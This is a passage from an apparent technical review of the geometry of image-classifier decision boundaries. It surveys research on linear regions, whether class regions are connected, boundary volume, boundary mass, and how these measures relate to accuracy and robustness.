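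The account of the threshold is slightly oversimplified. In simpler models, the peak comes where training error first reaches zero. At width 10, however, the networks fitted most of the correctly labelled images but still missed some of the mislabelled ones, and training error reached zero only at a much greater width.

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result by another method in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*. They altered each training image by increasing amounts and measured how steeply the training loss changed. The steepness also followed double descent, with higher peaks around images with wrong labels. Small networks that could just fit the data fitted it sharply, while large ones predicted even the wrong labels over large volumes around the images. They also found settings in which a smoother function did not generalise better.

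*Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) extends the fragmentation score to hidden layers. It takes a layer's activations for three images, constructs the plane through them, and passes each point on the plane through the remaining layers to get its label.

### Exact slices of piecewise linear networks

A grid of sampled points can miss any class region small enough to fit between them. For ReLU networks, *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by computing the decision boundary on a plane exactly, up to rounding error. It does so using the network's linear regions, which are sets of inputs that share the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs.

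SplineCam starts with a polygon on the slice. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into cells. Within a cell, the first layer is linear, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines, which cut the cell into smaller ones. SplineCam repeats this for each later layer. In each final cell the logit gap is linear, so any boundary there is a straight segment where the gap is zero.

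For example, suppose a and b are the coordinates on a slice and the logit gap is b − 0.3 − max(0, a − 0.5). The line a = 0.5, where the hidden unit switches on, divides the slice into two cells. In the left cell, the boundary is the horizontal line b = 0.3. In the right cell, it is the line b = a − 0.2, which meets the left segment at a crease at (0.5, 0.3) and rises to b = 0.8 at a = 1.

SplineCam's exact computation is slow, taking about seven minutes to find 1,000 linear regions in a VGG-16 with 138 million weights, and it does not apply to networks with smooth activation functions. One picture in the SplineCam paper highlights every point where any two of the 200 classes tie, so many of its lines may not be decision boundaries, since a third class may score higher there.

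Humayun and colleagues tracked the decision boundary of a small network as it learned to tell Egyptian cats from tabby cats. On two planes through the input space, the boundary hardly moved between epochs 50 and 100, changed suddenly by epoch 150, and was almost still from epoch 200 to 300. On one of the planes, it moved out of view. A boundary that disappears from a single plane may therefore have only moved elsewhere in the input space.

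### Similar accuracy, different linear regions

Researchers have long used the number of linear regions to measure how complicated a function a network can compute. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick proved that networks with random initial weights have far fewer than the 2ⁿ regions that n units might allow. The average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units.

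Networks with similar accuracy can have very different linear regions. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) attribute this to "optimization techniques". They trained every network with the same optimiser, Adam, but varied the learning rate (the step size) and the use of batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

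They took 1,000 MNIST test images and found the linear region around each one. For each of the ten classes, they then searched that region for the point where the class was most probable, and counted how many classes were the classifier's top prediction at their own points. A count of 1 means the search found no decision boundary inside the region.

| Network | Learning rate | Accuracy | Average number of classes |
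|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | 97.8% | 1.12 |
| Plain | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 8.77 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.001 | 97.9% | 1.08 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.0001 | 98.3% | 2.62 |
| Dropout | 0.001 | 97.5% | 1.01 |
| Dropout | 0.0001 | 98.2% | 1.05 |

The two plain networks differ in accuracy by about 20 test images in 10,000, but the linear region around a typical image lies almost entirely in a single class region in one network and reaches into nearly all ten in the other. The latter result contradicts a conjecture by Hanin and Rolnick that two points in the same linear region are unlikely to get different labels. In small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the linear region around an image reached into an average of 7.8 classes in the plain network and 2.9 in the one with dropout, at accuracies of 68.2% and 69.2%.

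These numbers are weak evidence about the boundary near the images. In both plain MNIST networks, the farthest point the search found was on average about 25 units from the test image, in a space whose longest diagonal is 56, so the other classes may be very far away. Two networks can also have different linear regions but the same boundary. For example, adding the output of one extra ReLU unit to every logit creates a new crease in the function without changing any label.

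SplineCam also compares two networks of equal accuracy. Humayun and colleagues trained VGG-11 and VGG-16 with data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) on a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. Both networks were about 51% accurate, but VGG-16, which has more layers and weights, had denser linear regions around the test images.

### What a slice leaves out

A slice is a two-dimensional plane in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space and, like a random line, almost never contains the direction to the nearest boundary. A flat boundary 0.25 from an image is typically about 10 units away on a randomly oriented plane. Two networks can therefore have similar slices and very different boundary distances. The grid can also be too coarse to locate a close boundary precisely. If two photographs are 20 units apart and the grid has 50 points along each side, neighbouring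 points are about 0.5 apart, and a boundary 0.25 from an image falls between them.

Humayun and colleagues suggest that a single slice may be enough to characterise the linear regions around an image. They cut 20 randomly oriented slices through each of five training images, and found that the average region size varied much less between slices than the sizes of individual regions varied within a slice. But randomly oriented slices would resemble one another even if the decision boundary were very close to the image in a few directions, because hardly any of the slices would contain those directions.

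Fragmentation also depends on the mapping method. *ShapDBM* (2026) studies decision boundary maps, which flatten a whole dataset into two dimensions instead of cutting a plane through it. For a digit classifier, one map was nearly unusable because it split a class into so many separate regions. A map based on how much each input feature contributed to the prediction had only a few zones per class, and some zones matched a clear type of image, such as bright digits on a dark background or dark digits on a bright one.

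Separate patches on a slice may belong to the same connected region. For example, a plane can cut a doughnut in two separate discs, although the doughnut is one piece. Two points in the same patch are in the same connected part of the class region, but points in different patches may still be joined by a path through the region that leaves the plane. Fawzi and colleagues searched for such paths directly, and *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) tests whether closed loops within a region can be filled in without leaving it.

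## Whether each class forms one connected region

Slices cannot show whether a class region is one piece, because patches that are separate on a slice may join outside it. Topology, the study of the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, has two definitions that help here.

A region is path-connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside it. It is simply connected if, in addition, every closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it, or equivalently, if a disc-shaped surface inside the region can fill every such loop. A disc has both properties. A ring is path-connected but not simply connected, because a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point. A region made of two separate discs is not path-connected. Simple connectedness rules out only holes that a loop can encircle, so a ball with a hollow centre is still simply connected,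 since any loop can slide round the hollow and shrink to a point.

### Connectedness is not automatic

In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) proved that some networks can only have connected class regions. In these networks, no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, counting the input as the first layer. The weight matrices must also have full rank, and the activation function must be invertible, like leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The proof starts at the last hidden layer, where each class occupies a convex and therefore connected region. Inverting the layers one at a time, back to the input, keeps that region connected.

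The guarantee fails with ordinary ReLU units, even in narrow networks. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs and two units in every layer. It puts the points (0, 0) and (0, 5) in the same class but gives the other label to every point whose second coordinate is between 1 and 4, so no path within the class joins them. Common image classifiers don't meet the conditions. ResNet-50, for example, uses ReLU, and its first layer expands 150,528 input values to 802,816.

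A computer can work out the topology of a decision boundary exactly if the network is very small. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) did so for randomly initialised networks with two to four inputs and one or two hidden layers. With thousands of inputs, researchers have to search for paths and check points along them.

### Searching for a path

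In the same paper as their curvature measurements, Fawzi and colleagues describe an algorithm that takes two images with the same predicted label and searches for a path between them on which every point has that label. It first takes the midpoint of the straight line between the images. If the network gives the midpoint another label, the algorithm makes the smallest change it can find that restores the shared label. It then checks points along the straight segments from each image to the midpoint. If any of them has another label, the algorithm repeats the procedure on each half until every checked point has the shared label.

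They ran the search on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds. The first kind was two validation images with the same predicted label. In the second, one of the images came from another class and was altered so that the network gave it the same label as the other image. In the third, one was random noise altered to get the same label. The algorithm found a path for every pair.

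The paths were almost straight. The later version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), reports that the paths had about ten intermediate points and were on average 0.01% longer than the direct line. A path with a single bend in the middle is that much longer if the bend is off the line by 0.7% of the distance between the endpoints. GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 gave similar results.

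The regions are not convex, however. A convex region contains every mixture of its points. On ImageNet, a random mixture of two images from one class region stayed in the region about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually did not. (The 80% refers to single mixtures, so the share of lines that stay in the region from end to end may be lower.)

Fawzi and colleagues checked each path at intervals of a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images. They note that this does not formally prove that the whole path stays in the class, because the boundary could cross the path between two checked points. A class could also have a small separate region that contains none of the tested images. Still, 3,000 successes out of 3,000 would be very unlikely if the regions were split into many pieces of similar size.

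Other search methods give the same result. Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, started with a chain of points along the straight line between two images and moved the points to lower the loss, using spring-like forces to keep them evenly spaced. They tested 25 pairs of CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-50. Straight paths joined 19 of the pairs, and bent paths joined the other six.

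Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, set a stricter condition. The loss had to stay below 0.001 along the whole path, which means that the network gives the class a probability of at least 99.9%. They found the point of highest loss on the straight line, moved it at right angles to the line until the loss was low, and sent the path through the new point. By repeating this where necessary, they connected every pair they tried.

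### Why paths are so easy to find

Part of the explanation is probably that images lie close to the decision boundary, which also makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a tiny change can give almost any image a chosen label, then a tiny change is also enough for the algorithm to move a midpoint that falls outside the class back into it. That would explain why the algorithm can connect a photograph of a puma to altered noise as easily as to another photograph of a puma.

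Vrabel and colleagues suggest a more general reason that does not depend on training. To illustrate, we can divide the input space into small cubes and label each one at random, with a 10% chance of "frog". In two dimensions, each cube is a square with four neighbours. It has 0.4 frog neighbours on average, so frog squares form small clumps. In 3,072 dimensions, each cube has 6,144 neighbours, about 614 of them frogs, so nearly all the frog cubes join up. Vrabel and colleagues present this percolation argument as a conjecture, because a real network gives neighbouring inputs related outputs instead of independent ones. They expect this dependence to make connections more likely. In support, they found a low-loss path between two synthetic inputs in an untrained ResNet-18.

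If they are right, connectedness is weak evidence of what a network has learned, and it isn't clearly desirable either. Nguyen and colleagues trained a narrow network to separate pictures of a digit 1 that were nearly upright from pictures tilted by 15 to 20 degrees to either side. Their theorem implies that the network must put the left-tilted and right-tilted images in one connected region. They found a path between the two groups that passed through images that looked nearly upright but that the network confidently classified as tilted.

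Large networks have connections like this between very different images. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from a photograph of a goose and changed it step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that would affect the network's confidence most, and added a small correction to keep the confidence high. The final image looked like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with almost full confidence. The straight line from the original photograph to this image also stayed in the goose region.

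They then tested how much of the space between such images a region fills. They took triangles with an original photograph at one corner and final images of this kind at the other two, and measured the share of points where the network's confidence was no more than 0.1 below its confidence in the original. For a ResNet-50, the share was 51% with standard training and 79% with adversarial training. For DeiT-S, a vision transformer, it was 67% with standard training and 43% with adversarial training. So regions can differ a good deal in shape between networks even when they all contain these long connections, although these networks also differ in how they were trained.

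### Filling a loop

A path-connected region can still have holes, even in a space with many dimensions. Removing a line from three-dimensional space leaves every remaining pair of points connected by a path, but a loop around the line can no longer shrink to a point. Removing a flat 3,070-dimensional subspace from 3,072-dimensional space has the same effect.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) look for such holes in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They take four images that a network labels the same and join them in a closed loop of points with that label. An algorithm then keeps the loop fixed and tries to fill it with a mesh of four-sided pieces, starting with one piece that spans the whole loop. If a piece fails the label check, the algorithm divides it into smaller ones and moves any new corner that has the wrong label until it has the right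 one. These moves were tiny in the three meshes that they examined in detail.

A piece also passes once its diameter is at most 0.5 grey levels, measured as the root-mean-square difference in pixel values on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. If some pieces are still too large when the algorithm reaches its limit on the number of divisions, the loop counts as unresolved.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in six pretrained networks. The algorithm filled all 6,000.

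The researchers also ran the algorithm on an artificial region with a known hole, because a perfect score would mean little if the algorithm could fill any loop. The region was a ring in two coordinates and extended without limit in the other 3,070. When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, a loop around it was still unresolved after 14 rounds of division, with 14,732 pieces that were too large. The algorithm used a single piece to fill a loop that did not go around the hole. It also detected holes with a radius of 0.5, 1 and 4 grey levels, but when the radius was 0.25 or less, it wrongly reported the loop as filled.

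The holes it can miss are large enough to matter for adversarial examples. For an image of CIFAR size with pixel values from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.5 grey levels is a Euclidean length of about 0.11. Nearly half of the images Paiton and colleagues tested on a standard ResNet-50 were closer than that to a boundary, so decision boundaries do have structure at this scale. A denser check of two meshes for the Swin-T network found the wrong label at 6 of 8,450 points, all in pieces that had been accepted because they were small.

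Swaminathan and Akgün also tried other size thresholds on smaller sets of loops, and a few attempts failed at each one, including 6 of 249 at 1.0 and 3 of 121 at 0.125. Failures were about as common at the coarsest threshold as at the finest, so small holes are unlikely to explain them. The limited number of repair attempts is a more likely explanation.

### The same result with different effort

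All six networks passed the test on every loop, so their topology does not distinguish them at this resolution. The work needed to fill the loops varied widely, however. The algorithm needed no division for 41.5% of the loops in Swin-T, but for only 6.5% of those in DenseNet-121. The average mesh size ranged from 4,462 to 24,248 pieces across the networks, and the medians differed even more.

| Network | Type | Median pieces per mesh |
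|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 15,430 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | convolutional | 14,764 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 8,101 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 2,260 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | convolutional | 981 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 360 |

Swaminathan and Akgün advise against concluding that Swin-T has simpler class regions than DenseNet-121, because the effort also depends on the algorithm and the choice of images. For each class, they used the first four suitable images that the network assigned to it, so the loops could differ between networks. The order of the images also matters. Four images can form a loop in three orders, and in about one class in five, changing the order changed whether the algorithm had to divide the mesh. In a tenth of the classes, the largest of the three meshes had at least 1,321 times as many pieces as the smallest for ConvNeXt-Tiny, and at least 607 times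 as many for Swin-T.

The averages over 1,000 classes still carry some information despite differences this large within a class, since much of the variation should cancel out. But they depend on both the networks and the selection of images. A fairer comparison would use the same loops for every network, restricted to images that all the networks label alike.

Filling loops took more effort in untrained networks than in trained ones. Swaminathan and Akgün made this comparison using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100. With random weights, one of the networks gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so they subtracted each class's average logit from its score to get a usable variety of predictions. The algorithm filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the random ones, where the median mesh was about 7.5 times as large. The other 643 loops may go around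 real holes, or the algorithm may have reached its limit on divisions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the random networks had adjusted scores and different loops.

Swaminathan and Akgün saved two networks with different seeds at several stages of training and tested up to 100 loops at each stage, one per class. Effort did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy.

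| Epoch | Accuracy, seed 0 | Median pieces, seed 0 | Accuracy, seed 1 | Median pieces, seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 25,942 | 24.6% | 23,499 |
| 3 | 42.0% | 6,483 | 43.1% | 16,180 |
| 10 | 55.0% | 15,105 | 57.3% | 9,720 |
| 30 | 67.8% | 15,987 | 68.3% | 18,082 |

After three epochs the two networks were about equally accurate, but the median mesh for one was 2.5 times as large as for the other. By the end of training the difference had shrunk to 13%. Mesh size varied so much from loop to loop that the earlier gap could easily be due to chance in which images formed the loops.

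## How closely boundary geometry follows accuracy

Mickisch and colleagues found that, within a single network, misclassified images tend to lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found a similar pattern in logit gaps across 48 runs of convolutional networks. A randomly chosen correctly classified image had a larger gap than a randomly chosen misclassified one about 87% of the time.

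It is less clear whether boundaries differ systematically between more and less accurate networks. If they do, we can infer more about a network's boundary from its accuracy than comparisons of similarly accurate networks suggest.

### Measuring how much boundary there is

A boundary that twists between the classes has more surface than a flat one, so the amount of surface is a natural measure of complexity. Nobody can measure a 3,071-dimensional surface directly, but an indirect method works, and it also works for a curve on paper. If we shade everything within a small distance r of a curve of length L, the shaded strip is 2r wide and L long, so its area is about 2rL. For a circle of radius 1, the strip for r = 0.1 is the ring between radii 0.9 and 1.1. Its area is π(1.1² − 0.9²) = 0.4π, which is exactly 2 × 0.1 × 2π.

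Sampling random points then gives an estimate of the length. If the circle lies in a square of area 16 and 7.85% of random points in the square fall within 0.1 of the circle, the strip has an area of about 1.256. Dividing by the strip's width, 0.2, gives a length of about 6.28, or 2π.

In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko apply this idea to neural networks. Weyl's 1939 formula gives the volume of the layer within ε of a smooth surface as 2ε times the size of the surface, plus terms in ε³ and higher powers that depend on curvature. For small ε the extra terms are negligible, so the share of random points within ε of the boundary is proportional to the boundary volume, which is the amount of boundary in the region.

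To estimate the share of points close to the boundary, they draw 100,000 random points and apply the fast gradient sign method to each, changing each pixel value by at most ε. A point counts as close if its label changes. The sampling error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If the true share is 10%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. But the attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the estimate is a lower bound.

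The attack also measures distance by the largest change to any pixel value, while Weyl's formula needs Euclidean distance. For a flat, randomly oriented boundary in CIFAR-10's image space, the ratio of Euclidean distance to the attack's distance is about 44 and hardly varies, so the substitution would only rescale the results. (The paper's formula gives a ratio of 0.8 because it omits the square root of the number of pixel values, but this affects all networks with the same input size equally.) A trained network's boundary, however, is not randomly oriented. If one network relies on a few pixels and another on all of them, the method will measure less boundary for the first even when both boundaries are the same size.

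Most of image space looks like static, so Burfitt and colleagues concentrate on small cubes around the training images and around points on the boundary between classes. They find these boundary points by bisection along the line between two training images with different labels. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each pixel value can differ by up to 0.05 from the centre of the cube, which puts a typical sampled point about 1.6 units from its training image.

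### Boundary volume and accuracy

Burfitt and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks had two or three convolutional layers. They varied the dropout rate (the share of units switched off) in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5, and trained ten networks at each setting. For convolutional networks, the dropout rate that gave the best accuracy was close to the rate that gave the least decision boundary near the training images.

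| Dataset and optimiser | Dropout rate with best accuracy | Dropout rate with least boundary near training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | highest tested | highest tested |
| MNIST, Adam | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 0.3 to 0.4 | about 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Convolutional networks with less boundary near the training images tended to be more accurate. The paper's abstract calls volume "inversely proportional" to accuracy, which is too strong. On CIFAR-10, the volume started to rise again while accuracy stayed level. The volume between classes generally increased with dropout in all four experiments, so more accurate networks often had more boundary there.

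Dropout could also have affected accuracy and volume separately. Training length changed with the dropout rate, from 30 epochs to 80 for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Comparing the ten networks at a single dropout rate would remove both problems, but the paper compares averages across rates.

The pattern was weaker for fully connected networks. On MNIST, accuracy peaked at a dropout rate of about 0.1, near the minimum in volume around the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, that volume fell steadily as dropout increased, and the best accuracy coincided with a maximum in the volume between classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had three small peaks, which matched three dips in the volume between classes, though the results were noisy. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy occurs near a turning point in one measure or the other. Because there are two measures, and either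 a peak or a dip counts as a match, a match could plausibly occur by chance.

### Earlier positions on complexity

Older kinds of classifier tend to develop convoluted boundaries when they fit noise in the training data, which led to the expectation that less boundary means better accuracy on new images. Two papers from 2022 questioned whether deep networks behave this way.

Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, argued that the boundary of a fully trained network is too simple to explain how well the network generalises. Yao trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and plotted its last-layer features (its internal summaries of the images) for the cat and dog training images, along the two directions in which they varied most. Late in training, the boundary was ragged where cats and dogs overlapped, but it became nearly straight once the network fitted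 every training image. The network still confused cats and dogs in the test set more than any other pair. Earlier versions of the network gave a better indication of this confusion. At 99.87% training accuracy, the cat class's boundary with dogs was the most crowded of its nine boundaries.

The straight line is less surprising than Yao suggests, because the last layer is linear and the boundary between two classes in feature space is therefore flat at every stage of training. The ragged patches must come from the plotting method, which averages the features of nearby training images to label each point on the plot. The plots are good evidence of how well the network has separated its training images, but the curvature measurements showed that the boundary in pixel space can still bend sharply.

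Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones argued in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* that robust networks need more complex boundaries than ordinary ones. For each training image, they computed the distance to the nearest blend of images from another class. If training requires the label to stay the same over at least that distance, the boundary may have to bend around the blend, which takes more than one flat piece. The smallest such distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.58. An earlier estimate of how much robustness is possible, half the distance between the two closest images of different classes, is 1.38.

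Kienitz and colleagues then tested networks on the 132 CIFAR-10 blends that were close enough to matter. In one comparison, the robust network gave 79% of the blends the same label as the original image, and the ordinary network gave 62% the same label. In another, the figures were 93% and 52%. They take this as evidence that the robust networks have more complex boundaries, but a network would also keep its label if the boundary were farther away. Their results don't contradict the finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary, because the paper defines complexity as the number of flat pieces, whatever the angles between them.

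Training with changes larger than the threshold reduced both robustness and accuracy on new images. Most of the blends were blurs with no recognisable object, so keeping the original label amounted to training the network on wrong labels. The relation between complexity and accuracy may therefore depend on why the boundary is complex.

### Boundary mass in feature space

Boundary volume gives equal weight to all the surface in a region, including parts far from any photograph. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, count images near the boundary instead. They use a pretrained network to turn images into features, then fit a linear classifier to those features for a new task. Boundary mass is the share of held-out images whose features lie within a small distance t of the classifier's boundary, divided by t and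 by the share of images in the smaller predicted class. If 40 of 1,000 images lie within 0.1 of the boundary and the smaller predicted class has 40% of the images, the boundary mass is 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 1.

The measure is meant to predict how many labelled images a new task will need. Doubling the spread of the features at right angles to the boundary halves the boundary mass, while stretching them parallel to the boundary leaves it unchanged. In tests on eight pairs of CIFAR-100 classes with two pretrained networks, doubling the spread at right angles reduced the average number of labelled images needed from 3.62 to 2.08 per class, while stretching parallel to the boundary changed it by only 0.02. This supports a causal link between boundary mass and the number of labels needed. Stretching the features isn't a practical way to save labels, however, because Zhang and colleagues used the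 full set of labels to find the direction to stretch.

A more practical use of boundary mass is to choose between pretrained networks that look about equally good. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of CIFAR-100 classes and four networks. They defined the label budget as the number of labelled images per class needed to reach 90% of the best accuracy with full data. They used conventional measures to narrow the choice to two networks, then used boundary mass to pick one. This roughly halved the average excess over the best network's label budget, from 0.058 to 0.030 labelled images per class, but the excess was already tiny.

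They also compared pairs of networks whose full-data accuracies on the same task differed by at most one percentage point. Across 176 such pairs, the network with less boundary mass had the smaller label budget 54.3% of the time, counting ties as half. This is barely better than chance, though some tasks were so easy that several networks needed only the minimum number of labels.

Boundary mass can also change a lot while accuracy barely changes. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on boundary mass while training linear classifiers with many classes. In four experiments, boundary mass fell by 16% to 36% and accuracy changed by at most 0.17 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet with 50 labelled images per class, boundary mass fell from 660 to 420, while accuracy went from 72.15% to 71.98%.

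Part of this drop may not involve the decision boundary. With many classes, the measure adds up the mass around each surface where one class's logit is zero. Adding the same constant to every logit would move all these surfaces without changing any predicted label. On five-class tasks, however, the measure and a count around the actual decision boundary ranked pretrained networks similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

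When Zhang and colleagues instead trained an entire ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a related penalty, boundary mass fell by 6% and accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1%. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised accuracy to 54.6% without reducing boundary mass. Accuracy can therefore improve whether or not boundary mass falls.

### Accuracy and robustness in 326 ImageNet models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 ImageNet models on nine measures. One was adversarial robustness, defined as the share of its accuracy that a model keeps under each of two standard attacks, combined as a geometric mean. This roughly measures how far images lie from the model's decision boundaries.

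More accurate models tended to be more robust, which contradicts a hypothesis by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict. Accuracy also rose with most of the other desirable properties, such as reliance on the object instead of the background. However, with 326 models, a rank correlation of only about 0.11 is statistically significant, so a significant correlation can still be weak.

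Each block below compares closely matched sets of models to show how much robustness can vary at similar accuracy. A1, A2 and A3 are training recipes that combine newer techniques and differ mainly in how long they train the model.

| Models | Training | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 per group | standard | 79% | 0.12 |
| | A3, 100 epochs | 78% | 0.32 |
| | A2, 300 epochs | 80% | 0.41 |
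| | A1, 600 epochs | 80% | 0.47 |
| 25 per group | standard | 81% | 0.16 |
| | self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 84% | 0.24 |
| 11 per group | standard | 82% | 0.12 |
| | adversarial | 74% | 0.52 |

The A1 recipe nearly quadrupled robustness while raising accuracy by one point. In the second block, accuracy and robustness rose together, and in the third they moved in opposite directions. This fits the finding by Paiton and colleagues that training method affects boundary distance more than accuracy does. Individual models can differ even more: a ResNet-50 and the vision-language model CLIP-L/14 were both 76% accurate, but their robustness was 0.03 and 0.32. (CLIP is also 17 times as large and learned from far more data.)

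Hesse and colleagues suspect that the A1 recipe moves the boundary away from the images. A network can also resist these attacks because its gradients are too small to guide them, but tests with a stronger set of attacks led to very similar conclusions overall. The gain in resistance to attacks did not extend to ordinary damage such as JPEG compression. On images with such damage, the A1 models kept only 6% of their accuracy, while the models with standard training kept 50%.

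### Consistency under mild changes

Kalita and Singh studied everyday changes instead of attacks. They altered each image in six ways: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged and one minus the average change in the network's confidence. If five of the six alterations preserve the label and confidence changes by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.867.

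Consistency depends partly on the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits. Altering an image can change its label only if the gap is at most √2 times the length of the resulting change in the logits. In the extreme case, the top logit falls by 1 and the runner-up rises by 1, so a change of length √2 closes a gap of 2. Kalita and Singh found that, for images with similar gaps, the logits moved about equally far whether or not the network had labelled the image correctly. The images whose labels changed mostly had small gaps.

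The main comparison covered four convolutional networks on each of four datasets, for 16 configurations in total. The networks were already trained on ImageNet, and Kalita and Singh trained only a new final layer. Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.586, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.87. A straight-line relation between them therefore accounts for about a third of the variance (0.586² = 0.343), and the interval corresponds to a range of 13% to 76%.

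Even that third mostly reflects differences between datasets. Over 99% of the variance in accuracy among the 16 configurations is between datasets, because accuracy was about 63% on retinal scans and 95% on STL-10, a set of ordinary photographs. Calculating the correlation separately for the four networks on each dataset gives very different results.

| Dataset | Range of accuracy | Range of consistency | Correlation |
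|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1–88.3% | 0.911–0.936 | 0.99 |
| STL-10 | 94.5–96.6% | 0.972–0.979 | 1.00 |
| Intel scenes | 91.1–92.2% | 0.970–0.977 | −0.73 |
| Retinal scans | 62.3–65.1% | 0.930–0.945 | −0.60 |

Four networks are too few to trust any one of these correlations, but the relation between accuracy and boundary geometry is clearly not uniform. On the retinal scans, the least accurate network was the most consistent.

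On CIFAR-10, vision transformers had consistency scores from 0.945 to 0.961, higher than those of convolutional networks. They were also more accurate, at 92.6% or above, so accuracy rather than architecture may explain the difference. The retinal scans are a better test of architecture because the transformers were slightly less accurate on them on average (about 61%, compared with 63%). Their consistency was still slightly higher, at 0.943 compared with 0.937.

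The strongest result in favour of accuracy comes from 13 networks that Kalita and Singh adapted to CIFAR-10 with the same procedure. Accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on corrupted ones almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and consistency added almost nothing to the prediction. This relation is partly expected, since a network that mislabels a photograph will usually mislabel a corrupted copy too. Still, clean accuracy is enough to predict which of these networks will make fewer mistakes on corrupted images.

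### Why a correlation leaves room for differences

Boundary geometry can differ between networks with the same accuracy, even if it follows accuracy over a wide range. With a correlation of 0.586, the typical spread of consistency around the trend line is √(1 − 0.343) = 0.81 times its overall spread, so knowing a network's accuracy narrows the likely range of its consistency by only about 19%. If both scores followed bell curves, the more accurate of two random networks would also be the more consistent one about 70% of the time.

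The correlation also shrinks when the networks have similar accuracies. If the accuracies were spread only a tenth as widely, with the same trend line and the same scatter around it, the correlation would drop from 0.586 to about 0.07, and accuracy would account for about half a percent of the variance. Researchers who compare networks ranging from 60% to 95% accuracy can therefore find a clear relation, while others who compare networks within a few points of one another find almost none, even if both groups sample from the same population.

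In further tests on the retinal scans, three networks with similar accuracy differed in how often the mild alterations changed their labels. Kalita and Singh trained one ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned all the layers of another ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2, both pretrained on ImageNet. The ResNet-18 trained from scratch was 75.3% accurate, and its label changed 4.7% of the time. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 was 74.2% accurate, and its label changed 12.3% of the time. The MobileNetV2 was 73.9% accurate, and its label changed 18.7% of the time.

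## Testing networks on images that lie between two classes

A test set contains few images that could reasonably belong to either of two classes, so it shows little about where a network switches from one to the other. Researchers can generate such images and compare the labels that different networks give them. They can also ask people to label the images, which gives a human boundary to compare with the network's. Distance, curvature and slices do not provide this comparison.

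### Mixing pixels and mixing codes

The simplest way to make an in-between image is to average two photographs pixel by pixel. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) point out in *Categorical Perception* that this only superimposes the two originals. The label a network gives the blend is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a real borderline case.

The mixing ratio also does not reliably match what people see. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed 81 people pixel blends of CIFAR-10 images, told them the two classes, and asked for the share of each. On average, people judged equal blends to be 50/50, but they judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. Their average confidence was 0.63 for equal blends and 0.79 for blends dominated by one image.

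A statistical filter may not catch the bad blends. The 2019 paper *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* tested a model that estimates how probable an image is, and found that on CIFAR-10 it consistently assigned higher probabilities to pixel blends than to real photographs.

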